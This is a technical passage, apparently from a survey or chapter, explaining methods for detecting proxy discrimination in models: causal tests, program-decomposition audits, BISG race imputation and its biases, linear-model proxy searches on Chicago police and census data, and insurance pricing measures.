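Here R is the model's prediction, and do(P = p) means setting P to p for everyone. Only the predictions enter the equation, so rewriting a program without changing its output cannot change the verdict.

This approach does not satisfy Explicit use. In the coin example, let P be a pregnancy record that the model combines with the flag Y. Half of the customers get the booklet if the record is set to 1 for everyone, and half get it if the record is set to 0. The model therefore passes, as the masked retailer did, even though changing one customer's record alone would change whether she gets the booklet.

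The verdict also depends on a causal graph, and *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) points out that it is only as good as that graph. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that data cannot always settle the matter for a related criterion, "unresolved discrimination", which occurs when the protected attribute affects the prediction along some path that does not pass through a variable whose use people have accepted. They show that two graphs from earlier work by Hardt, Price and Srebro can produce exactly the same data, with the same best possible predictions, although only one contains unresolved discrimination. Even with unlimited data, an auditor could not tell which verdict was right. In the shop, it is fairly safe to assume that pregnancy affects purchases and not the reverse, but experts could easily disagree about how race, income and neighbourhood affect one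 another.

### Checking the inputs

*On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models* (Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a causal test that a regulator could apply to a bank without seeing all of its software. The bank discloses the system's inputs and how it obtains them, and lets the regulator run the system on chosen cases. The bank can also ask the regulator to declare some variables, such as salary, "allowed". The system is fair if changing the sensitive variables while the allowed variables stay fixed never changes the decision about an applicant. This must hold for every applicant, whereas Kilbertus and colleagues compare probabilities.

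That test catches only proxies that change when the sensitive variable changes. The religion of an applicant's parents predicts the applicant's own religion but is not caused by it, so Chockler and Halpern treat all causes of a sensitive variable as sensitive too. A bank might also learn from social media which religious holidays applicants celebrate. Religion affects which holidays people celebrate, but the bank's software takes the holidays as a separate input, so changing the entry for religion doesn't change them.

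For such inputs they add a statistical check. Knowing the inputs that are not allowed, alone or together with the allowed ones, must not shift the probability of a sensitive fact by more than a set fraction of a standard deviation. In the shop, half the customers are pregnant, so the standard deviation is 0.5. Learning that a customer bought vitamins raises the probability of pregnancy from 0.5 to 1, a shift of one standard deviation.

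All three versions of the harmless program would therefore fail, because the check tests what the inputs reveal, not what the program does with them. This violates Dummy, since an input can fail the check even if the program ignores it. If the shop persuaded the regulator to allow purchases, all three versions would pass, but so would the masked retailer, because its only other input, engagement, adds nothing to what purchases reveal about pregnancy. The framework gives equivalent retailers the same verdict, but it cannot distinguish the harmless shop from the masked one.

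The test's verdict also depends partly on how the model is built. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a system derives salary and impulsivity from gender, and both are low for women and high for men. The system approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity, so it approves everyone. With no allowed variables, it is fair. If the regulator allows salary, the test keeps a woman's salary low while changing her gender to male. Her impulsivity becomes high, the system refuses her, and it counts as unfair. A program that simply approved everyone would make the same decisions and pass.

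The checks are also hard to carry out. Deciding whether a system is fair for every possible applicant is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. A system with 1,000 yes-or-no inputs has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible applicants. Chockler and Halpern propose testing only the people who apply, which is feasible when there are few sensitive variables and each has few values. The statistical check needs enough applicants with each combination of inputs. A bank with better machine learning than its regulator might also find associations that the regulator misses.

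A dishonest bank could also hide a proxy while preparing its data. In another example from Chockler and Halpern, the regulator allows salary and lets the bank convert foreign salaries into a single currency. During the conversion, the bank replaces the last digit with 0 for men and 1 for women, so that 87,325 becomes 87,320 or 87,321. The bank can now base every decision on gender while appearing to use only salary. To catch this, the regulator has to examine how the bank computes each input, and Chockler and Halpern admit that this "will clearly require an alert regulator".

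## Finding proxy use in models that can be read as programs

The 2017 definition of proxy use is about the parts of a program, so an auditor can check each part against it in turn. Datta and colleagues wrote software that calculates each part's association with the protected information and its influence on the output, then reports every part that reaches both thresholds.

The software first rewrites the model in a small language that has numbers, variables, arithmetic, comparisons and if-then-else expressions. A decision tree becomes nested if-then-else expressions. A rule list is a tree in which each question leads either to an answer or to the next question. A random forest combines the outputs of many trees, so it becomes a sum of such expressions. Logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no decisions, becomes a weighted sum compared with a cut-off.

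The masked retailer's program, for example, branches on whether the customer bought vitamins or lotion, then checks her engagement in each branch. Going through the parts gives this list:

| Part | Association with pregnancy | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole program | 0 | 0.50 |
| Bought vitamins or lotion? | 1 | 0.50 |
| Product bought | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Branch for buyers of vitamins or lotion | 0 | 0.25 |
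| Branch for everyone else | 0 | 0.25 |
| High engagement? (in one branch) | 0 | 0.25 |
| High engagement? (in both branches) | 0 | 0.50 |

The outputs "send" and "don't send" never vary, so they score 0 on both measures. With an association threshold of 0.6 and an influence threshold of 0.1, the software would report only one witness, the question about vitamins or lotion, which people would then have to judge.

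The question about engagement appears in both branches, so the software tests each occurrence separately and then both together. Repetition like this is common in forests. In a forest of three trees the researchers trained on the Adult census records, the same strongly associated expression appeared in all three.

### What the guarantees cover

Datta and colleagues prove that their algorithm is sound, meaning that everything it reports meets the definition of proxy use, and complete, meaning that it reports everything that does. Both results follow almost directly from the method, which checks every part of the model against the definition.

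The guarantees are therefore limited by the definition and by how the software splits programs. The software would find nothing in the version of the masked retailer that hides its inference in an even-number test, provided that ε was high enough that the product number itself was not flagged. It can also miss a proxy that is spread over several different expressions. Suppose one branch of a tree checks for lotion and another checks for zinc, and each check is associated with pregnancy but has an influence of only 0.06. With δ at 0.1, the software would report neither, even though the two checks together might change 12% of decisions. If both branches checked for lotion, the software would test the two occurrences together and could report them.

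Sums are a partial exception, because the software considers any selection of their terms. A more general search would test collections of unrelated expressions, but it would have far more candidates to check. The researchers left that trade-off to future work.

They also tested the software on a planted proxy. They trained one tree to predict students' grades and another to predict their alcohol consumption, then inserted the second tree at random positions in the first. The software found the inserted tree every time. The theorem already guaranteed this, so the experiment mainly checks the code.

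### The cost of the search

Influence takes the most computation because its definition requires replacing each person's result with everyone else's. With 48,000 people, there are about 2.3 billion pairs of people for each part of the program. The software has three ways to reduce this computation.

It can take a random sample of pairs. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the number of pairs needed to estimate influence to within α, with a probability of error of at most β, is

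n = ln(2/β) / (2α²)

An estimate that is within 0.01 of the true value 95% of the time needs about 18,400 pairs, however large the data set is.

The software can also skip people who never reach the part in question. A branch for customers who bought lotion has no effect on anyone who didn't, so its influence is the share of people who reach it multiplied by how often the swap changes their output. A branch reached by fewer than 10% of people therefore can't have an influence above 0.1.

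Finally, the software can count results in advance in a contingency table, which records how many people have each combination of a part's result and the protected attribute. It can calculate the association directly from this table. The table also speeds up the influence calculation, because a yes-or-no question has only two possible results to swap in. The software can try both for each person and weight them by how common they are, which takes 96,000 runs instead of 2.3 billion.

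These savings work well for trees and forests. On a desktop computer, with models trained on the Adult dataset, their running time grew in proportion to the number of people in the data, while the running time for logistic regression grew with the square of that number. A weighted sum of age, education and hours worked can take a different value for almost everyone, so a table of its values is hardly shorter than the data.

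For all three types of model, the running time was also proportional to the number of parts. This is a much bigger problem for logistic regression, because any selection of terms in a sum counts as a part, whereas a tree has only about as many parts as it has questions and answers. A sum of three terms has seven selections, and a sum of 30 has more than a billion. A forest with many trees has the same problem, because its output is a sum over the trees. An auditor can save some time by calculating influence only for the parts that pass the association check, but still has to check every part for association.

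### Marital status in the Adult data

In the main demonstration, a hypothetical financial company wants to find customers with high incomes. Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict income from the Adult dataset, which has about 48,000 rows. They withheld marital status from the tree because customers might see its use as a violation of their privacy, and kept it for the audit.

The software found a strong proxy that used the "relationship" column. This column is essentially a more detailed version of marital status, since its values include "husband" and "wife". An analyst reading the column names might well have noticed this without the software.

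The researchers then deleted the column and trained the tree again. The new tree's predictions had a low association with marital status overall, but one part of the tree still exceeded 0.1 on both association and influence. That part tested whether a person was aged 31 or under, was of the sex coded as 0, and had a capital loss of at most $1,882.50. Few people would have identified this combination by reading a list of columns. Also deleting all three features could have made the model less accurate, so the researchers altered that part of the tree instead.

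This is one tree trained on one data set, so it doesn't show how often a new proxy replaces a deleted one. But it is good evidence that this can happen in ordinary training without anyone intending it, even when the final decisions have a low association with the protected attribute.

### False alarms

The more parts of a model an auditor tests, the more likely it is that some will appear associated with protected information by chance. If an auditor tested 1,000 parts that were all unrelated to marital status, and accepted a 5% risk of a false positive on each, about 50 would appear to be associated with it.

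Parts with many possible values are especially prone to this. Suppose that half of a sample has the protected attribute and that some quantity takes a different value for every person. Even if the quantity is random noise, its value identifies the person within the sample, and therefore whether they have the attribute. In a sample of *N* people, its association with the attribute is 1/log₂ *N*. With 1,000 people that is 0.1, enough to reach the threshold from the Adult study.

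Datta and colleagues suggest two safeguards. The first is to repeatedly split the data in two, search for proxies in one part, check the findings in the other, and accept only those that recur in enough of the splits. The second is a permutation test. The auditor repeatedly shuffles the protected attribute among people, which destroys any real association, and counts how often the shuffled data produce an association as strong as the observed one. This test would expose the random noise, since its score would be the same 0.1 in every shuffle.

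To allow for the number of tests, the auditor divides the acceptable risk of error by the number of parts. For 1,000 parts and an overall risk of 5%, a part passes only if fewer than about one shuffle in 20,000 matches it.

The permutation test only checks whether a part is independent of the protected attribute, while the definition requires an association of at least ε. In a sample of 48,000 people, if a yes-or-no question agreed with marital status 52.6% of the time, the test would easily detect the association, though it is only about 0.001. An auditor therefore can't use the test to determine whether a part that scored 0.11 in the sample exceeds 0.1 in the population. The researchers acknowledge the limitation and leave a better test to future work. They write that the test is correct only when ε is 1, but they presumably meant 0, which is the value for independence on their scale.

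### What an audit needs

For all of these calculations, the auditor needs the program, a representative sample of the people it makes decisions about, and each sampled person's protected attribute.

An unrepresentative sample can distort estimates of influence as well as association. In the invented model that scored customers on lotion, zinc and wine, lotion changed the decision only for people who bought zinc and no wine. If the sample contained no such people, lotion would appear to have no influence.

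The audit also depends on an honest operator, since a dishonest one could supply a different program from the one in use. Because companies may be reluctant to reveal their models, Datta and colleagues expect the auditor to be an employee or a trusted third party.

The companion paper on discrimination describes a method by Adler and colleagues that does not require reading the program. It alters the features until a chosen set of algorithms can no longer predict the protected attribute from them, then measures how much accuracy the model loses. According to Datta and colleagues, this relies on those algorithms' ability to learn how the features are related. The method estimates how much the model depends on proxies, but it doesn't identify a part of the program that someone could judge or remove, and it still requires data on the protected attribute.

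Records of the protected information are often the hardest data to get. Few shops record pregnancy, and American lenders generally aren't allowed to ask applicants about race, except for mortgages. People may also decline to answer. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) gives the example of sexual orientation, where people who disclose it may differ from those who don't. France and many other European countries don't collect racial statistics at all.

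Datta and colleagues accept that an auditor might have to infer the protected attribute first. They recognise that it seems odd to draw a prohibited inference to prevent one, but argue that the purpose justifies it. Even if they are right and the law allows the inference, some of the inferred values will be wrong.

### Race estimated from names and addresses

The most common method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates a person's race from their surname and where they live. It starts with the racial composition of people with that surname, then uses Bayes' rule to adjust for the neighbourhood. For example, suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and that a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in a certain neighbourhood. The odds that a resident with that surname is Black are 40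 × 3 to 60, or two to one, so the estimated probability rises from 40% to 67%.

The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has used BISG to look for discrimination by lenders, including in a case that led to a $98 million fine against a car-loan company. Critics objected that the method seemed to exaggerate racial gaps. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explained how this can happen, using an invented city with two neighbourhoods. The high-income neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the low-income neighbourhood has the reverse. An auditor who knows only people's addresses assigns everyone in the high-income neighbourhood to group A and everyone else to group B.

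Suppose a lender approves everyone with a high income and nobody else. It approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 40 percentage points. But the auditor sees approval rates of 100% for group A and 0% for group B. The auditor's errors are correlated with the loan decisions, since the members of group B mistaken for group A are exactly those who got loans.

An alternative is to count each person partly in both groups, in proportion to the estimated probabilities. A resident of the high-income neighbourhood would count as 0.7 of a person in group A and 0.3 in group B. In this example, that gives the correct gap of 40 points. It is less successful if the lender treats neighbours from the two groups differently. In a second example, the lender approves group B at a rate ten points higher than group A within each neighbourhood, but still prefers high incomes:

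| Lending policy | True gap | Gap using the likeliest group | Gap using probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| High incomes only | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Preference for group B among neighbours | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |

Chen and colleagues also compared the two approaches on about 17 million American mortgage applications that recorded the applicant's race. They estimated race from the applicant's neighbourhood alone, because the public records contain no names. Assigning each person to a single group overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while using probabilities understated them. The results also depended on the probability threshold for assigning a race. A threshold of 90% left 63% of applicants unclassified, compared with 6.5% at a threshold of 50%.

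*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) separates two opposing errors using the records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had reported their own race. A version of BISG that also uses first names labelled about a third of the Black voters as white. The researchers linked each voter to the average car-insurance premium for a person of their age and gender in their zip code. Based on self-reported race, the linked premiums averaged $2.66 a month more for Black voters than for white voters.

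To isolate the effect of mixing the groups, the researchers gave every voter the average premium for their true race and then compared the groups by estimated race. The gap shrank to $1.71. But when they used the actual premiums with estimated race, the gap grew to $3.42. The estimates tended to assign people to the group that dominated their neighbourhood, so the voters labelled Black came disproportionately from mostly Black areas, where premiums tended to be higher. The gap for Asian voters instead shrank, from $2.04 to $1.77.

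These premiums varied only with zip code, age and gender, so errors linked to address probably mattered more here than they would for most lenders. But an auditor who has only estimates of race can't easily tell which of the two errors is larger. Xin and colleagues recommend using such estimates to decide what to investigate, not as a definitive measure of discrimination.

### How imputed attributes affect a search for proxies

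The studies of BISG measure gaps in outcomes, but the same errors also affect the measured association between a protected attribute and a part of a program. Errors unrelated to that part make the association look weaker. Suppose an auditor's record of pregnancy is right for 90% of customers, and its errors are unrelated to lotion purchases. If lotion purchases match pregnancy for 90% of customers, they would match the record for only 82%. The measured association would fall from 0.36 to 0.19, and an auditor who set ε at 0.2 would miss the lotion purchases.

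If the auditor estimates the attribute from the same data the model uses, the opposite can happen. In the city with two neighbourhoods, suppose the lender's program checks whether an applicant lives in the high-income one. The result matches the applicant's true group 70% of the time, an association of only 0.06. But it matches the auditor's estimate every time, because the auditor estimates the group from the neighbourhood alone, so the result looks like a perfect proxy.

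*Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026), which audits income gaps in the Adult dataset as if race were unknown, gives two further reasons for caution. A ready-made estimate of race may be poorly calibrated for the people under study, and the features used to produce it may affect their income directly.

However, *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2022) shows that the estimated probabilities can be wrong about individuals as long as they are right on average within certain groups of people. When comparing approval rates, for instance, the relevant group is everyone a model approves, and when comparing error rates, it is everyone the model is wrong about.

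The same reasoning should work for proxy use, because the association depends only on a table of counts. If the estimated probabilities of pregnancy are right on average both among customers who bought lotion and among those who didn't, adding them up gives the correct table. The auditor would need the estimates to meet this condition for every part of the program being tested. Exact probabilities based on all the model's inputs would meet it, since every part is calculated from those inputs.

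Producing such an estimate still requires people's true attributes. Diana and colleagues have in mind an organisation that holds the sensitive data and supplies estimates to others that build models. A company that held enough of the data could run the audit on it directly.

### Auditing without a file of protected attributes

*Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* observes that fairness problems are largely intractable without any demographic information or assumptions. Researchers have therefore recently looked for ways to use such information without permanently recording it.

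*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind in use at LinkedIn. About 6% of LinkedIn's American members have reported their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey. LinkedIn tried to correct for self-selection among these members, but the corrected results were reliable only for the direction of a gap, not its size. It now combines the survey answers with BISG probabilities for other members.

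Two teams carry out each measurement. One holds the probabilities, and the other holds the scores and outcomes of the system under test. The first team randomly changes some of the survey answers, which protects respondents if someone compares the results of several measurements. Both teams then encrypt their data so they can match members and calculate weighted totals without seeing each other's records, and they decrypt only the totals. The measurement system never assigns anyone a single race, and it deletes the individual estimates afterwards.

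This makes the protected data safer to use but not more accurate. The results can still be biased if the system being tested treats people with the same surname and neighbourhood differently depending on their race. LinkedIn also uses the system to measure gaps in how well its rankings work for different groups, not to search for proxies inside them.

A similar arrangement could in principle support such a search. Calculating influence doesn't require the protected attribute, so the team that owns the model could do it alone and submit only the influential parts for an association test. Each test would need only totals. But an audit might involve hundreds of parts, and comparing many totals can reveal facts about individuals. LinkedIn requires a minimum number of people in each measurement and forbids some measurements, partly to prevent this.

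Auditors also need to disclose how they got their labels. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) points out that missing labels can change both the gaps an audit reports and the remedy it recommends, and that some groups may be more likely than others to lack labels. For example, if few pregnant customers agree to tell a shop they are pregnant, an audit's findings for those who do may not hold for the rest.

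## Proxies spread over many inputs of a linear model

The 2017 software had the most difficulty with weighted sums, because it had to check every selection of terms. Even then, it could miss a proxy made up of all of one term and half of another. In 2018, Yeom and colleagues developed a method that can search a linear regression model for such proxies in less than a second.

### Fractions of a term

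A linear regression model has the form

Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ

Yeom and colleagues define a component of the model as any sum that takes a fraction of each of these terms:

P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with every α between 0 and 1

A fraction of 1 includes the whole term and a fraction of 0 leaves it out, so every selection of whole terms is also a component. If the fractions were not limited to between 0 and 1, any weighted sum of the inputs would count as a component, however little it had to do with the model's own weights. With the limits, x + 2y is not a component of x + y, because y would need a fraction of 2.

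The association between a component and the protected information Z is their squared correlation:

Asc(P, Z) = Cov(P, Z)² / (Var(P) Var(Z))

Squared correlation measures only straight-line relationships, but those are the only ones a linear model can use. Unlike the 2017 measure, it also accounts for how far apart values are. In the gym example, the locker weights scored only 0.23 on the 2017 measure, but their squared correlation with sex is 0.997.

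Influence needed a new definition too. Counting changed outputs works for yes-or-no decisions, but almost any swap changes a numerical prediction at least slightly. Yeom and colleagues therefore use the average squared change. Replacing one person's value of P with another's changes the prediction by the difference between the two values, and the average square of that difference is twice the variance of P. Dividing by the same quantity for the whole model gives

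Infl(P) = Var(P) / Var(Ŷ)

They also prove that variance is essentially the only measure with three reasonable properties: it is never negative, it is zero only for a component that never varies, and its value for the sum of two uncorrelated components is the sum of its values for each.

The whole model has an influence of 1, but a component can have more because terms can cancel. For the lender whose ten-point penalty for a neighbourhood and ten-point bonus for a budgeting course cancel out, the penalty has a variance of 25 if half of the applicants live in that neighbourhood. If the terms other than the penalty and bonus have a combined variance of 5, the final score also has a variance of 5, and the penalty's influence is 25/5 = 5.

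Proxy use again requires a single component to reach both thresholds, ε and δ.

### Components as arrows

Suppose a shop scores its customers by adding a term for spending on toiletries and a term for the share of spending that goes on supplements. Let Z be 1 for pregnant customers and −1 for everyone else, and let W be 1 for customers who spend a lot overall and −1 for those who spend little. Half of the customers are pregnant, half spend a lot, and the two facts are independent. The shop's program contains neither Z nor W, but its two weighted terms happen to equal

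toiletries term = 2Z + 4W

supplements term = 2Z − W

The score is their sum, 4Z + 3W. Because Z and W are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, a component aZ + bW has variance a² + b² and an association with Z of a²/(a² + b²).

| Component | Value | Association with pregnancy | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toiletries term | 2Z + 4W | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Supplements term | 2Z − W | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Whole score | 4Z + 3W | 0.64 | 1.00 |
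| Half the toiletries term plus the supplements term | 3Z + W | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| A quarter of the toiletries term plus the supplements term | 2.5Z | 1.00 | 0.25 |

With ε at 0.85 and δ at 0.3, no selection of whole terms is a proxy, but the supplements term plus half of the toiletries term is. The supplements term alone slightly understates pregnancy among big spenders. Adding part of the toiletries term corrects for this, but adding all of it overcorrects.

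Yeom and colleagues picture each variable as an arrow whose length is its standard deviation. Uncorrelated variables are at right angles, so Z can point east and W north. The toiletries arrow goes two steps east and four north, and the supplements arrow goes two steps east and one south. All the components fill the parallelogram with these two arrows as sides.

A component's association with Z is the squared cosine of the angle between their arrows. With an ε of 0.85, only arrows within about 23 degrees of due east or due west meet the association threshold. The whole score points 37 degrees north of east, outside this range, but the component with half of the toiletries term points 18 degrees north of east, within it. Influence depends on length, so δ excludes arrows that are too short.

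With *n* inputs, the picture may need *n* + 1 dimensions, and the directions close enough to Z form a pair of cones. The geometry is otherwise the same, and an auditor can calculate all the lengths and angles from the variances and covariances of Z and the inputs.

### Finding the longest arrow in the cone

The exact search finds the most influential component that meets the association threshold. Geometrically, this is the longest component whose arrow lies inside a cone. The search runs once for components that rise with Z and once for components that fall as Z rises. The model contains a proxy if and only if at least one of the two results has an influence of at least δ, since no other component with enough association has more influence.

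In the shop, the longest such arrow combines all of the supplements term with about 58% of the toiletries term. Its influence is 0.47.

Finding the longest arrow is hard with many inputs because it means maximising length over a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Such a region can have several corners that are each farther from the starting point than any point nearby, so a method that keeps moving outward may stop at one of these corners and miss a more distant one.

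Yeom and colleagues therefore also give a convex version. It replaces the length of the combined arrow with the sum of the lengths of its parts, α₁‖β₁X₁‖ + … + αₙ‖βₙXₙ‖, where ‖βᵢXᵢ‖ is the standard deviation of the model's i-th term. The search then becomes a second-order cone program, a standard problem that software can solve quickly and reliably.

The sum of the lengths is never less than the length of the combined arrow, just as a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The convex version can therefore overestimate influence but never underestimate it. If its estimate is below δ, the model contains no proxy, but if the estimate reaches δ, the model may or may not contain one.

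In the shop example, the convex search picks the same component as the exact search but estimates its influence at 0.94, twice the true figure, because the two terms point in quite different directions. With δ at 0.6, the convex search would raise a false alarm.

An auditor can calculate the true association and influence of any component the convex search returns. If both reach their thresholds, the component is a proxy. If either falls short, a different component of the model might still be a proxy.

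### Exempting one input

Sometimes people have already decided that a model may use a particular input even though it is associated with the protected information. Yeom and colleagues call this input the exempt variable, here X₁. A proxy P is exempt if it meets both of these conditions:

- without its X₁ term, P is no longer a proxy
- Asc(P, Z) < Asc(X₁, Z) + ε′, where ε′ is a small tolerance

Without the requirement about P's remaining terms, an operator could excuse a strong proxy by adding some of the exempt variable to it. The limit on association deals with inputs that make the exempt variable a better proxy. Suppose X₁ is exempt, X₂ is uncorrelated with Z, and X₁ + X₂ = Z. If Z and X₂ both have a variance of 1, then X₁ has an association of only 0.5 with Z. Adding X₂ cancels the part of X₁ that is unrelated to Z and leaves a perfect proxy. Removing X₁ from this proxy leaves only X₂,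 so a rule with only the requirement about remaining terms would excuse the proxy, and an operator permitted to use X₁ could in effect use Z itself.

The search needs only small changes. To find proxies that don't depend on X₁, the auditor fixes X₁'s fraction at 0. To find proxies that are much stronger than X₁, the auditor raises the association threshold from ε to Asc(X₁, Z) + ε′ if the latter is higher. Any proxy that either search finds is not exempt.

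### A police risk score in Chicago

Yeom and colleagues first tried the method on the Strategic Subject List, a model the Chicago Police Department used to estimate a person's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or perpetrator. Its eight inputs included age, previous arrests for violent offences and gang membership. Its creator had said the model avoided variables that could lead to discrimination, so the researchers expected to find weak proxies at most.

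The public data gave each person's inputs, score, race and gender, but not the model itself. The researchers kept the 290,085 complete records of people listed as black or white and as male or female, and trained a linear regression to reproduce the scores. This reconstruction explained about 80% of the variance in the scores. The results for race were:

| Minimum association, ε | Greatest influence found by the exact search | Overestimate from the convex search |
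|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.88 | 1.69 |
| 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| 0.04 | 0.043 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 0.0065 | 0.027 |
| 0.06 | 0.0028 | 0.0085 |
| 0.07 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |

The exact search stopped early at 0.04 and 0.05 because of a numerical problem. At 0.05, the convex search returned a component with a true influence of 0.0080, so the exact search had missed the best answer.

These associations are squared correlations, so an association of 0.05 is a correlation of about 0.22. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either threshold much higher than 0.05. The reconstruction contains no proxy for race when both thresholds are 0.05, but it does when ε is 0.03, which is a correlation of 0.17. Proxies for gender were somewhat weaker.

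Gang membership was the input most strongly associated with both race and gender. When the researchers exempted it, every remaining proxy had an association with race below 0.033. They concluded that much of the proxy use came from gang membership, which they considered a plausible cause of involvement in violence.

This is decent evidence about the reconstruction but only partial evidence about the police model. The regression missed a fifth of the variance, which could include uses of the inputs that a linear model cannot represent. Those uses could be either more or less closely associated with race.

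### Crime rates in American communities

The second data set, Communities and Crime, combines 1990 census data with 1995 FBI crime figures for 1,994 American communities. Yeom and colleagues removed the columns that measured race directly and those with missing data, which left 90 inputs. They trained a linear regression to predict each community's violent crime rate, as a deliberately naive attempt at predictive policing. The protected information was the percentage of residents who were black minus the percentage who were white.

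This model contained much stronger proxies. One combined 58 inputs, with an association of at least 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. The best single input had an association of only 0.73, so an auditor who set ε at 0.8 and checked inputs one at a time would have found nothing. Checking every subset of 90 terms would take about 10²⁷ tests. Reviewing variables individually is still common. Sharma describes research which found that American lenders often sort variables into green, yellow and red lists and look for those highly correlated with a protected group.

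Another component had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5. Its influence was this high because other inputs cancelled most of its variation, which makes the result harder to interpret. Regression can give two nearly identical census variables large weights with opposite signs. A component that includes only one of them will then vary enormously, even if real communities that differ much on one variable also differ on the other. The proxy with 58 inputs is better evidence that race shapes the predictions.

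The predictions were also more strongly associated with race (0.65) than actual crime rates were (0.48). Yeom and colleagues say the model amplifies the bias in the data. Some of the increase would occur anyway, because predictions leave out the random part of crime rates. If that part is unrelated to race, a model that explained 74% of the variance would raise the association from 0.48 to 0.65 without adding any bias.

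Exempting a single variable made little difference because related variables produced proxies nearly as strong. After what they call a cursory analysis, the researchers doubted that the inputs behind the proxies were justifiable. In any case, a list of 58 inputs, each with its own fraction, would be hard for anyone to judge.

A NeurIPS reviewer of Yeom and colleagues' paper objected that neither experiment could validate the method, since nobody knows which proxies the models really contain. The theorems partly address this objection because they guarantee the result for the given covariances, but they don't cover errors in the covariances themselves. Across 1,994 communities, the best freely weighted combination of 90 columns of random noise would typically have a squared correlation of about 0.045 with race. Components allow less freedom in the weights, but an auditor using the recommended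 ε of 0.05 on such a small data set should still allow for chance. Chance can't explain an association of 0.85, and it matters little with eight inputs and 290,085 people.

### Several exempt variables

Yeom and colleagues left for future work how to allow more than one exempt variable and how to train models that contain no strong proxies in the first place.

Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, including Datta, took up the first in *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (2020). Their approach applies to any model, not just linear ones. An employer names a set of critical features, such as a coding test for software engineers. The employer may also use other features, such as reference letters, but only to the extent that they don't add to the disparity between groups. The method divides the total disparity into an exempt part, which the critical features explain, and a non-exempt part.

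They treat combinations the same way Yeom and colleagues treated the case X₁ + X₂ = Z. If a critical feature and an ordinary one each reveal nothing about gender but together reveal it, any effect on the decision counts as non-exempt.

Dutta and colleagues list six properties that a measure of non-exempt disparity should have. For example, it should be zero when every feature is critical, never rise when the critical set gains a feature, and detect masking. They prove that no measure based on the data distribution alone can have all six. Their own measure does, but it requires a causal model of how the protected attribute affects the features. Yeom and colleagues' exemption rule needs only covariances, so it is much easier to apply, but it handles only one variable and only linear models.

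*dsld* (2024), a software package for teaching statistics, lets users shrink the weights of chosen proxies when training linear and logistic regression models, with a separate setting for each proxy. Users have to name the proxies, which would be difficult when a proxy is spread over 58 inputs.

### Proxies in insurance prices

Researchers in insurance have developed a parallel approach, also based on variance. It asks why a price depends on an input, which squared correlation cannot show. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, who don't cite the 2018 paper, give a simple example. Let X be a permitted input spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let D be 1 for members of a protected group and 0 for everyone else. The probability that a policyholder belongs to the group equals X, and expected claims are

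½ + X + D

An insurer that leaves out D will charge ½ + 2X, because X now predicts D as well as having its own effect. Lindholm and colleagues compare this with the closest price that doesn't infer D from X, which is 1 + X. Their measure of proxy discrimination is the variance of the difference between the two prices, divided by the variance of the actual price:

Var(X) / Var(2X) = ¼

Under the 2018 definition, the price has an association of ⅓ with D and an influence of 1. These scores would be the same if D had no effect on claims and X caused the whole slope, but the insurance measure would then be zero. The insurance measure therefore deals better with cases like the sickle-cell gene, where an input is associated with a protected group but affects the outcome in its own right. However, the auditor needs data on outcomes as well as group membership to estimate each group's expected claims.

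Lindholm and colleagues applied the measure to a motor insurer's records from around 2000, which included 41,608 claims and policyholders' ethnicity in five anonymous categories. When they fitted prices without using ethnicity, differences between the groups' average prices accounted for 6.4% of the variance in prices, but the measure of proxy discrimination was 0.28%. They judged this substantial after comparing it with the effects of deliberate distortions. Proxy discrimination was greatest for drivers aged around 20 in the group with the most frequent claims. One undisclosed input contributed more to it than any other, and a few inputs seemed to reduce it.

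Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, instead split the effect of a small change in one input into a proxy effect and the input's own effect. For a protected attribute with two values, the proxy effect is the change in the probability of belonging to one group, multiplied by the difference in expected claims between the groups. In the example with ½ + 2X, both factors are 1, so half of the slope of 2 is a proxy effect and the other half is X's own effect. In two real sets of insurance claims, they found weak but systematic proxy effects related to gender.

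Other measures express the effect in money. *A scalable toolbox for exposing indirect discrimination in insurance rates* (2025), a working paper for the Casualty Actuarial Society, defines a policyholder's "proxy vulnerability" as the difference between a premium that ignores the protected attribute and one that controls for it. In the same example, a policyholder with X = 1 pays 2.5 instead of 2, and one with X = 0 pays 0.5 instead of 1.

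## Which uses of a proxy are acceptable

No measure of proxy use shows whether the use is wrong. Income can be a proxy for health in a credit model, but few people would object to a lender considering income. Datta and colleagues therefore have people, such as a compliance team of lawyers, ethicists and engineers, judge whether each detected proxy use is acceptable.

An audit gives such a team a witness (a piece of the program), its place in the model and its two scores. This is much easier to judge than the whole model. A reviewer who learns that the model tests for low education can ask whether education should decide who sees an advertisement for contraceptives, which is hard to do knowing only that the model's decisions are associated with religion. But the witness doesn't show why education predicts the outcome, who loses from its use or how well the model would work without it, and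 most arguments about acceptability depend on those facts. Reviewers also have to be able to understand the witness. Most witnesses in the 2017 experiments were short, but the later proxy for race combined 58 inputs.

### Five cases from 2017
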